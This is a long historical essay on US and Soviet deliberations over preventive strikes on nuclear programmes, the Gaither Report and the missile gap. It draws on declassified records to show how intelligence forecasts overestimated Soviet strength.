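Until late 1963 nobody had examined closely whether the Chinese bomb would do the damage Kennedy feared. That October Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could hit China, but China could not hit the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry". He expected China to value the bomb mainly as a deterrent against attack on its own territory, a judgement the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has also highlighted. He worried more about the political effects, because China's neighbours might feel pressure to accommodate it.

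In terms of the bargaining theory, Robert Johnson was saying that the coming shift in power was small. A second study, which he finished in April 1964, dealt with the cost of stopping it. He compared four methods:

- an open American air attack, which would need too many flights to destroy every target
- an air attack by Taiwan, which lacked the aircraft and could not hide American help
- sabotage by agents inside China, whom the United States did not have
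- a parachute drop of about 100 Nationalist saboteurs, who could badly damage a site but not destroy it.

A successful attack would remove an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build a bomb. But Robert Johnson thought it would set China back only four or five years. China would probably start again underground, with better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Other countries would condemn an unprovoked attack. He concluded that the threat did not justify these risks, though he was willing to keep the covert option in reserve in case China committed open aggression.

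Robert Johnson also warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were, and this problem was worse than he realised. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had. They mistook the plant at Baotou, which made nuclear fuel components, for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready, and Johnson called it "possibly incompleteable", but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium by January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant standing. Secrecy, which Debs and Monteiro expect to invite an attack, also protected the Chinese programme, because the Americans could not be sure they knew what to hit.

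On 15 September 1964, after satellite photographs had shown a test tower in western China, President Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting the nuclear test go ahead rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and he agreed. They left open the options of attacking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for some other reason and of approaching the Soviet Union one last time. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower. When a senior CIA official asked about action against the sites that month, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut.

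Burr and Richelson do not single out one decisive reason why the United States held back, but they give most weight to President Johnson's determination to avoid war with China, which also led him to limit the war in Vietnam. The Soviet refusal to take part also mattered, because the United States would have acted alone and taken all the blame. Johnson was also running for election as the peace candidate. Moral objections seem to have counted for less than they had in 1950, and Robert Johnson thought about them mainly in terms of how other countries would react.

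China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, demanded strikes before China could build missiles or bombers to deliver its bombs. The Johnson administration relied instead on deterrence, trade controls and closer surveillance, but some officials thought it had underestimated the danger. George Rathjens of the American arms control agency pointed out that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. In 1965 Navy officials proposed sinking the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage, but China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

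China did not use its bomb to support attacks on its neighbours, so the State Department was right on the point that worried Kennedy most. The fear that the bomb would spread was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. If the United States had attacked in 1964, nobody would have learned how cautious a nuclear China would be. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's files, points out that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real.

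### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later the superpowers reversed roles. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969, and again in August on their Central Asian border. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but its arsenal was small and it had no missile that could reach Moscow. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

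It is hard to know how seriously Soviet leaders considered attacking China. Burr and Richelson describe a Soviet threat whose intent is still uncertain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, later wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had wanted to use nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Shevchenko said other officers objected that a few bombs would not subdue so large a country, while a massive attack could start a world war. His memoir is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders said to each other, far weaker than the American records of 1963 and 1964 are for discussions in Washington.

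The United States did not encourage an attack. In September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States could not ignore a major escalation of the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued, however, that President Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting Soviet action. China had by then scattered its forces over a vast territory, and the Soviet Union could not have counted on finding every weapon.

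The threat may also have been meant to force China to negotiate. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. If so, it was an attempt at coercion more than a plan for preventive war, and it partly worked. But it also gave China a strong reason to look for a powerful friend. Nixon already believed that China's nuclear potential called for a new approach, and he went to Beijing in February 1972. The Soviet Union had talked about destroying China's arsenal while it was small, but the arsenal kept growing and China ended up on good terms with the United States.

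## What did Sputnik and the Gaither Report set in motion?

The United States had chosen not to attack the Soviet Union while the Soviet arsenal was small. In the autumn of 1957, many Americans began to fear that they would soon be the weaker side. On 4 October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed only about 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal, but its rocket was a version of the ICBM that Soviet engineers had first flown successfully in August. A month later, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite that was six times as heavy and carried a dog.

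Reaching orbit takes slightly more speed than sending a warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. Sputnik therefore proved that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach American cities, but not that the Soviet Union had a usable weapon. Unlike a satellite, a warhead has to survive the heat of descent and land near its target, and in August the dummy warhead had broken up on its way down. The rocket was also slow to prepare, because its crew had to fill it with liquid oxygen shortly before launch. And a single launch did not show how many missiles Soviet factories would build, or how soon.

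On 7 November the National Security Council heard a secret warning that the Soviet Union might be able to disarm SAC with missiles by 1959. The Gaither panel had started work in the spring, before Sputnik, but the launch made its conclusions much harder to dismiss.

### From civil defence to deterrence

The Federal Civil Defense Administration wanted a national system of shelters. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Council ordered several studies of the idea on 4 April 1957. It assigned one to a panel of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer from the Ford Foundation. Robert Sprague, who ran an electrical company, took over when Gaither fell ill in September, but the panel's work is still known as the Gaither Report.

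The Council asked the panel to compare ways of protecting civilians in a nuclear war, including active defences to shoot down the attackers and passive ones such as shelters. It also asked the panel to look at the deterrent value of American striking forces in the course of this work. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Gaither told Eisenhower on 4 November that the group had concentrated mainly on the deterrent.

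The panel had good reason for the change, because it had concluded that air defences would do little against bombers that flew low or jammed the radar, and that existing shelter plans offered no significant protection. Civilians therefore depended on SAC to deter a Soviet attack. But if most of SAC's bombers were sitting unready on their runways, a surprise attack might destroy them. By this reasoning, protecting the bombers would do more for civilians than defending civilians directly.

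More than ninety people took part. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976), which reprints the report, lists among them the engineer Jerome Wiesner of MIT and the presidents of Williams College and the Brookings Institution. Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, and John McCloy, chairman of the Chase Manhattan Bank, sat on an advisory panel. The project members included Paul Nitze, who had led the team that wrote NSC-68, and employees of Boeing, Lockheed, Raytheon and Hughes, companies that could expect to gain from a build-up.

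The panel did little original research. It reviewed earlier studies and questioned the people who had made them. Its proposals for SAC drew heavily on a classified study by Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the air force. The intelligence agencies supplied the figures for Soviet forces. The panel conceded that the United States had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do or how that was changing, and urged the government to collect more, even at some risk.

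The Gaither Report was less cautious about the trend. The panel put Soviet output at just over a third of American output but growing 50 percent faster, and thought the two countries were already spending about the same on armed forces and heavy industry. If Soviet military spending kept rising as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed constant, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much within a decade. On Soviet intentions, the panel said only that it had found no evidence to refute the view that Soviet leaders were expansionist. It did not ask whether they would want to use such an advantage.

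### Four periods of danger

An appendix to the report divided the future into four periods. For each, the panel compared existing American programmes with the programmes it assumed the Soviet Union would follow. The panel called an attack "decisive" if it almost eliminated the victim's ability to strike back, reduced the victim's society to chaos, or did both.

Period A ran from November 1957 to 1959 or early 1960. The United States could make a decisive attack on the Soviet Union, which could make only a "destructive" one in return. But when tensions were low, both bomber forces were exposed on the ground, and a surprise attack by either side might almost completely disarm the other. SAC could fix this by keeping enough bombers ready to take off on warning. The United States could then attack decisively even if the Soviet Union struck first. The panel thought this might be "the best time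 to negotiate from strength", since the American position might never be as strong again.

Period B, the critical one, would last until 1961 or 1962. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have a significant number of ICBMs by 1959, while the United States would probably have neither a comparable force nor any radar that could detect a missile attack. No SAC base would be able to withstand one. Soviet missiles could destroy the American bombers on the ground, and Soviet bombers could then devastate the country.

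In Period C, which would end sometime between 1970 and 1975, both sides would have many more missiles. The panel assumed that by then the United States would have reinforced its missile bases, built a reliable warning system and put much of SAC on alert. An attack could still be decisive against a country without fallout shelters, but if that country had protected its bombers and missiles, its retaliation could be decisive too.

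In Period D, which had no end date, each side would be able to kill nearly all of the other's city dwellers, even those in blast shelters. The panel feared an "extremely unstable equilibrium", in which a temporary technical advance, such as a dependable missile defence, could let one country come close to annihilating the other. It ended the timetable by urging the government to keep trying for a dependable agreement to limit arms.

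In Period A both countries had a window of vulnerability, and the United States also had a window of opportunity. Powell's model predicts pre-emptive war in this kind of situation, because each side could gain so much by striking first. Putting SAC on alert would reduce the Soviet Union's incentive to strike first but not the United States' incentive, since Soviet bombers would be as exposed as before.

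### What the panel asked for

The panel ranked its proposals by value for money and put first those that would protect and strengthen the deterrent, at a cost of $19 billion over five years. The largest increase it proposed was in ICBMs, from a planned first force of 80 to 600 by mid-1963. It also wanted four times as many intermediate-range missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from bases in allied countries, and three times as many submarines carrying the new Polaris missile.

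A second group of measures, costing $25 billion, would protect civilians through better air defences, a missile defence for cities and a nationwide system of fallout shelters. These shelters would keep out radiation but not withstand a nearby explosion. The panel preferred them to blast shelters because people would have one to five hours to reach a fallout shelter.

All this would come on top of a defence budget of about $38 billion a year. In 1961, the most expensive year, the two groups together would add almost $12 billion, or nearly a third. The panel said the country could afford it, but that the full programme would require higher taxes and cuts elsewhere.

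### How Eisenhower and Dulles replied

When Gaither outlined the findings on 4 November, he said that an attack that day could knock out the Strategic Air Command on the ground. Eisenhower thought the American forces were stronger than the group had suggested, because they could disperse to overseas bases from which the United States and its allies could threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of attack for five years, during which the United States could strike harder than the Soviet Union. He thought the truly critical period would come after that.

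Eisenhower agreed that SAC should disperse its bombers, and thought money for defence should go first to protecting the striking forces. He was much less interested in shelters, because he did not see how the country could survive as an organised society if an attack destroyed half its cities and industry. He also worried about keeping public support for a long effort. He said Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, but it was hard to get them to accept an indefinite one without a crisis, and he did not want "government by crisis".

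At the full Council three days later, Dulles questioned whether military strength mattered as much as the panel believed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records his argument that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime. He said the Soviet Union had made no appreciable gains since, even though it now had a large nuclear force. Dulles therefore feared that the United States would spend so much on arms and shelters that it would lose the economic and political contest. He added that it could "write off" all its European allies if it built shelters they could not afford.

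Dulles's history is open to question, because Soviet troops had already occupied most of Eastern Europe by the end of the war and the American monopoly came too late to keep them out. But he had identified a gap in the panel's case. The panel had tried to show when the Soviet Union might be able to win a nuclear war, but had said little about how Soviet leaders would turn that ability into political gains. Dulles still fully accepted that the United States must keep a deterrent, whatever that required.

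After the meeting, Sprague gave Eisenhower and a few others information he thought too secret for the full Council. He told them that on a recent day when SAC was not on alert, only a small number of its bombers could have taken off within the likely warning time. Improved Soviet air defences would also have made it harder for those bombers to reach their targets.

A government that believed in the timetable might have considered attacking during Period A. Neither the record of the full Council on 7 November nor the summary of Sprague's briefing mentions preventive war. Eisenhower and Dulles also discussed the report together that day, so we can't tell from these two documents whether anyone raised the idea in private. The panel's written report proposed only arming and negotiating.

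### The leak

Eisenhower closed the Council meeting by suggesting that they see how long its contents would stay secret. In December the *Washington Post* published a long account by the reporter Chalmers Roberts, which portrayed a country in grave danger and included most of the panel's recommendations.

On 6 January 1958, the National Security Council discussed whether to release any of the Gaither Report. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1958), Vice President Richard Nixon said that what had appeared about the report was "fantastically worse" than the report itself. He saw no particular problem in publishing the recommendations, but thought publishing the timetable would be dangerous because of its effect on allies and other countries. Robert Cutler, the national security adviser, violently opposed releasing even a summary.

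Nixon had reason to worry about the timetable. If European governments believed that SAC would be helpless by 1960, they might doubt American protection and try to accommodate Moscow. A predicted window of vulnerability can cause political damage even if the forecast is wrong and nobody attacks. But keeping the report secret also kept its qualifications from the public, including the panel's complaint about the lack of facts. The leaked version was the one that lasted, and *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* links the report to the missile-gap claims that Democrats made in the 1960 election.

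### What the government adopted

The panel was asking for more spending while Eisenhower was trying to hold down the budget. To stay within $38 billion, the armed services were planning to shrink the army from 998,000 soldiers to 850,000 and SAC from 50 wings to 43, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 345th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). The panel's most urgent measures would have added $2.8 billion in the first year. Eisenhower told the Council on 14 November that he did not want to buy large numbers of missiles until they had passed their tests.

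By January the Defense Department had decided to fund roughly half of what the panel wanted, by dollar value. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* compares the panel's requests with the Defense Department's plans.

| Panel's request | Position in January 1958 |
|---|---|
| About 500 bombers able to take off on warning of a bomber attack | 157 ready, with 515 planned by mid-1959 |
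| Spread SAC over as many bases as practical | 31 bases, rising to 53 by mid-1961 |
| Radar to detect a missile attack, with a stopgap by early 1959 | First station due in late 1959, all three by the end of 1960 |
| 600 ICBMs by mid-1963 | 130 |
| 240 intermediate-range missiles by the end of 1960 | 120 by early 1960 |
| 18 Polaris submarines | Three funded, larger force under study |
| Reinforced shelters for bombers | Refused, because they would not protect the runways |

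The department came closest to meeting the request on bomber alerts, which was one of the cheaper requests. It cut the request for ICBMs most heavily, and later events support that decision. The 600 missiles requested would have been Atlases and Titans, and by 1965 the air force had replaced all its Atlases and the first model of Titan with missiles that it could launch much faster.

On 16 January the Council debated fallout shelters. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958), Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, estimated that shelters might save 50 million lives and cost about $125 a person. Dulles thought that building them would weaken the country's offensive spirit. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that if finished shelters would deter the Soviet Union, a large building programme might prompt it to strike before they were finished.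 He was describing a closing window of opportunity as Soviet leaders might see it. The Council asked for further studies, and neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy built a national shelter system.

The panel had called this perhaps the best time to negotiate, but fear of looking weak made that politically difficult, and the government did not take this advice either. On 6 January, at the meeting where officials discussed the leak, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser Harold Stassen proposed a two-year halt to nuclear tests, with eight to twelve inspection stations in each country. Dulles replied that everybody was looking for signs of American weakness, and that the Soviet Union would present any concession as a victory. Nixon assumed that a halt would freeze an American lead, and asked why the Soviets were so eager to stop testing. Dulles supposed that they already had all the weapons they needed to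 attack, and Strauss said that they could test in secret and overtake the United States. Eisenhower decided to keep to the existing proposals for the time being.

The Joint Committee on Defense Production, which published the Gaither Report in 1976, said in its foreword that Eisenhower had neither endorsed nor implemented the recommendations. This understates the recommendations' effect, since SAC's alert and dispersal plans achieved much of what the panel wanted. The foreword's claim that the larger increases in strategic forces came under Kennedy is better supported. The committee's vice chairman, Senator William Proxmire, was sceptical of new calls for weapons and civil defence, and the foreword presents the report as a warning against them.

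### How the forecasts fared

The Soviet missile force that was expected to make Period B dangerous did not arrive on time, as the next section explains. The United States also improved its defences faster than the panel had expected. By 1960 about a third of SAC's bombers were ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol that November, more than two years ahead of the schedule in force when the panel met.

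The forecast for Period C was more accurate. By the late 1960s each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But the panel had expected missile defences to matter more than they did. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit them, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. The panel had also hoped for a highly effective air defence by 1963, but later administrations cut air defences heavily because bombers were no longer the main threat.

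Nobody achieved the breakthrough that the panel feared in Period D, partly because of submarines. The panel had praised Polaris for its security from attack, yet left submarines out of its account of the 1970s. It also underestimated how accurate missiles would become. It expected that decade's missiles to have CEPs of thousands of feet, but the best American ones eventually got below a thousand. Such accuracy later revived the fear of a disarming strike.

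### One sound finding and one unsound one

The panel was right that SAC's bases were exposed. In January 1958, even after SAC had made improvements, only a tenth of its bombers could have taken off in time. The finding was about American forces, which Americans could inspect, so it did not depend on guesses about Soviet factories. The remedies were worth having whatever the Soviet Union did, since they would make SAC a more dependable second-strike force.

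An exposed force was dangerous only if the Soviet Union had the means to attack it, and the panel's evidence for that was much weaker. The panel noted that the Soviet Union was building few long-range bombers and apparently could not refuel its many medium ones in the air, but it took this as a sign that Moscow was shifting its effort to missiles. The evidence was equally consistent with the Soviet Union being, for the moment, poorly equipped to attack the United States at all.

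Even 100 Soviet ICBMs might not have been enough to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. The latest intelligence estimate was that the Soviet Union could have that many by mid-1959 at the earliest. SAC expected to have 44 bases in the United States by then, so a Soviet commander could have aimed two missiles at each. If each missile had an even chance of reaching its base and destroying the aircraft there, about eleven bases would have survived, along with any bombers overseas. These odds are only illustrative, and Soviet bombers might have destroyed more bases in a second wave. But Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country by relying on a new and unreliable weapon.

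By the three checks set out earlier, SAC was indeed weak, but the Soviet Union had no real window of opportunity in Period B. The shift in capability did not happen when predicted, and the panel had offered little evidence that Soviet leaders meant to exploit it.

### How a commission produces alarm

Most of the panel's members had no obvious stake in the outcome, and Lovett told the Council that they had reached their conclusions against their own liking and inclination. Even so, the way they worked made an alarming result likely.

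The Gaither committee had to look for weaknesses on the American side. It was not asked to study how a war would look to a Soviet planner, who would have had to worry about his own exposed bombers and the American bases around his borders. Its projections also assumed that Soviet programmes would advance while American ones stood still. This was a reasonable way to show what would happen if the government did nothing, but a government was unlikely to do nothing for five years. Commissions on AI can make the same assumption when they project a rival's progress.

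The warning also tended to become more certain as it was passed on. The intelligence estimate gave an earliest possible date for 100 missiles. In the body of the report, the panel wrote that the Soviet Union "may be able to" attack with ICBMs by 1959, but the timetable listed a significant force by that year as probable. Gaither then told Eisenhower that SAC would be highly vulnerable to the ICBM by 1959.

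The panel had many eminent members, which may have made its conclusions look better supported than they were. McCloy admitted to the Council that he had not visited SAC's headquarters and had to take other people's word for its vulnerability. They were right about that, but the same panel members also endorsed the forecast of Soviet missiles, which none of them could check.

Alarm could also help win public support for civil defence. Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, said in January that the public would back a large shelter programme only if the administration gave people a "terrific scare", which Eisenhower was unwilling to do. Eisenhower could question the panel's assumptions in private, but the public had to rely on leaks and could not read the timetable until the government declassified the report in 1973.

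## Was there a missile gap?

The intelligence agencies that supplied the Gaither panel's missile forecast had just been wrong about Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stands in different formations, so Western observers counted at least twenty. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this let analysts assume a total of up to forty, and they overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. In the summer of 1956 the U-2, an American spy plane, flew over nine Soviet bomber bases, and the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* reports that it found no Bisons at any of them. CIA economists also concluded from tail numbers in photographs of Bisons that the factory made them in batches of five, while the US Air Force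 had assumed ten. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

The agencies lowered their bomber forecasts but still assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a huge force aimed at the United States. Late in 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, says no solid evidence supported this forecast. He says Air Force intelligence took its earlier forecast of 500 bombers and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs".

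### The forecasts and the missiles

*National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957), written before the first Soviet ICBM flew, concluded that Soviet industry could produce whatever missiles the USSR developed, although a shortage of electronic equipment would hold it back until about 1958. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that built the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the real number was much higher. Symington took him to see CIA director Allen Dulles, whose staff investigated the claim and found nothing to support it. But Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction in the CIA's figures. His company thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so either the CIA was missing tests or its forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960 was wrong.

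The forecast was wrong. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), describes how a panel of outside experts met in August 1959 and learned that the Soviet Union had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 they had expected. The panel decided that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. In February 1960 the agencies adopted this view and began forecasting launchers as well as missiles, because the Soviet Union could not fire a missile without a launcher. They based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two.

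The agencies disagreed about what Soviet leaders wanted. The Air Force thought the Soviets were seeking decisive superiority, while the other agencies expected them to build a force large enough to deter an attack and perhaps to pre-empt one. By August 1960 the agencies had given up on a common forecast and set out three, with 36 dissenting footnotes. The table below combines Parkinson and Potter's figures with those in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the estimate of September 1961.

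| Date of estimate | Launchers in | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of majority range | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of majority range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
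| | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | agreed with majority | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | agreed with majority | 91 |

The Air Force's estimates of the Soviet missile force were always too high, and a large Soviet force would have helped it justify the large missile force it wanted for itself. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low estimates also served their interests. Few people at the CIA took those low estimates seriously, though they turned out to be the closest. The CIA had less at stake than any of the services, yet its August 1960 forecast for the following summer was nearly forty times too high.

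The same CIA forecast was only about four times too high for 1963. The agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the cumbersome rocket that had launched Sputnik. But in about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile with storable fuel. The agencies kept seeing tests of the old rocket and took them as a sign that a large force was coming.

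The danger to SAC depended greatly on which forecast was right. In August 1960, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies calculated that the Soviet Union would be able to severely damage most SAC bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961 under the Air Force's forecast, or late that year under the CIA's. The force that the Army and Navy expected could devastate American cities in 1961 but was too small to disarm SAC, so if they were right, the Soviet Union had no window of opportunity for a first strike.

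### How satellites settled it

By the spring of 1960, US intelligence agencies had examined about 95 suspected Soviet ICBM sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that nobody had photographed most of the country. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that building a force as large as the forecasts implied would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left some trace. But the agencies could not rule out such a force while large areas remained unphotographed.

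The U-2 could not fill the gaps in the intelligence. Eisenhower had stopped flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months because he worried about Soviet protests and hoped for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected missile bases in the north. Both turned out to be missile bases. Parkinson and Potter think photographs of them could have undermined the official forecasts more than a year before the agencies abandoned those forecasts.

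In August 1960 an American satellite returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. Analysts learned to recognise a missile base by comparing it with the launch pads at the test range, which let them rule out suspected sites. Other evidence also suggested that the Soviet Union had few missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Radar and other sensors showed that the Soviet Union had started testing two new missiles, which explained why it had built so few of the old ones.

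In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives their reasoning. They had good coverage of just over half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many of the suspected sites were empty, but two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places nobody had suspected. So the Air Force was right that unseen bases might exist, but wrong about how many.

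The uncertainty also explains why Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, gives a different number for 1961. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes his claim that the 1961 estimate credited the Soviet Union with "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. Later analysis also arrived at four, which is close to the low end of the agencies' range in 1961. The low end allowed for a few launchers at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk, while the high end was 25, in case the agencies had missed some bases. Ellsberg's number was right, but the agencies were less certain of it at the time than he claims. Even with 25 launchers, the Soviet Union would have been behind the United States.

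### Why Americans believed Khrushchev

In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper on Soviet statements. Sputnik had given them some reason to believe it, but the Soviet Union lacked the intercontinental missiles he claimed. Soviet factories were producing missiles in quantity, but most had a range of about 700 or 1,100 nautical miles. By September 1961 the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

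Soviet secrecy made Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles hard to disprove. The Air Force could cite them to ask for more missiles, and Eisenhower's opponents could use them to criticize his budgets. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

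Khrushchev was exploiting what Fearon calls private information, because his rival did not know how weak he was. But the bluff won him little. He had given the West six months to accept his terms for a German peace treaty, and he let the deadline pass in 1959 when NATO held together. The bluff also gave Americans a reason to build the missiles that would leave him further behind.

### What did Kennedy believe?

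John F. Kennedy warned about the gap long before he ran for president. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* (Kennedy 1958), he predicted that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. He feared that a Soviet missile attack would leave too few American forces to retaliate, but he thought the Soviet Union was more likely to use its missiles as a shield for subversion, small wars and blackmail of American allies, with no single step serious enough to justify a nuclear war. The United States had let the Soviet Union catch up during the American atomic monopoly, and he did not expect the Soviets to be as patient. He wanted more tanker aircraft and faster work on Polaris and the new solid-fuelled Minuteman ICBM, but he also said that a country in temporary danger should begin by working for arms reductions.

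In October 1960, as the Democratic candidate, Kennedy said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Some writers have excused him by saying that he had not seen the secret intelligence. Day rejects this excuse in *Of myths and missiles*, because Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on 23 July 1960 and covered Soviet missiles. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

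But the briefing does not show that Kennedy was lying. The CIA analysts' figure that Day cites, of no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs, was for 1960. A week after the briefing, the intelligence agencies issued an estimate in which the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 150 launchers by mid-1961 and 400 by 1963. If Dulles told Kennedy what the CIA expected, Kennedy had good reason to expect a gap.

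Kennedy had less reason to be sure of a missile gap than he suggested. An Arms Control Association article cites a study which found that he chose the Air Force's numbers over what administration officials told Congress. He was sometimes more careful, and the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him as wanting to avoid "conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers". U-2 photographs had shown only that the Americans could not find the Soviet missiles. The National Park Service goes further, saying that the photographs had exposed Soviet weakness and that Eisenhower could not reveal this without giving away his sources. Eisenhower suspected that there was no gap, but he could not have proved it before the election, even by publishing everything he had.

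The new administration changed its mind quickly. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told reporters informally that he had found no gap, which embarrassed the White House. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the television station WGBH that by February or March they had concluded the gap was in America's favour. This was months before the agencies lowered their estimate, but McNamara and Gilpatric were comparing whole arsenals, including bombers. In 1963 Kennedy asked McGeorge Bundy for a study of how the mistake had happened. He may have wanted a defence against the charge that he had invented the gap, but he may also have been puzzled.

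### What did the belief change?

Eisenhower had already given the main American missiles (Atlas, Titan, Polaris and Minuteman) the highest priority for development, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. He and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought that if a gap opened by 1961, new American missiles would close it by 1962. The first Atlas was ready for use in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty. The United States would have had all these weapons even if nobody had talked about a missile gap.

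Belief in the gap mainly affected how many missiles the United States bought and how soon. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two increases that together raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent (Preble, 2004, *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*). His administration sped up deliveries of Polaris submarines and enlarged the factories that made Minuteman missiles. Some of the money went to conventional forces, which Kennedy wanted for limited wars and for the Berlin crisis.

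Preble argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify a massive build-up. The timing partly supports him. If fear of Soviet ICBMs had been the main reason for buying Minutemen, the new estimate of September 1961 should have led to smaller orders. Instead the administration kept expanding the programme and eventually deployed 1,000. The false forecast helped start the build-up, which by then could continue without it because the Air Force was asking for many more missiles and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence.

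### The gap as seen from Moscow

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts, including his count of 600 heavy bombers. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* reports that he also said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value. In a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech was meant partly to warn the Soviet Union over Berlin. The administration also had its NATO allies in mind.

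The speech showed Khrushchev that the Americans had seen through his bluff and might know where his missiles were. His few ICBMs stood in the open, not in silos. American analysts did not expect the new Soviet missile to be ready until the second half of 1962, and the American force was growing every month, so the Soviet Union now faced the missile gap that Kennedy had predicted for the United States.

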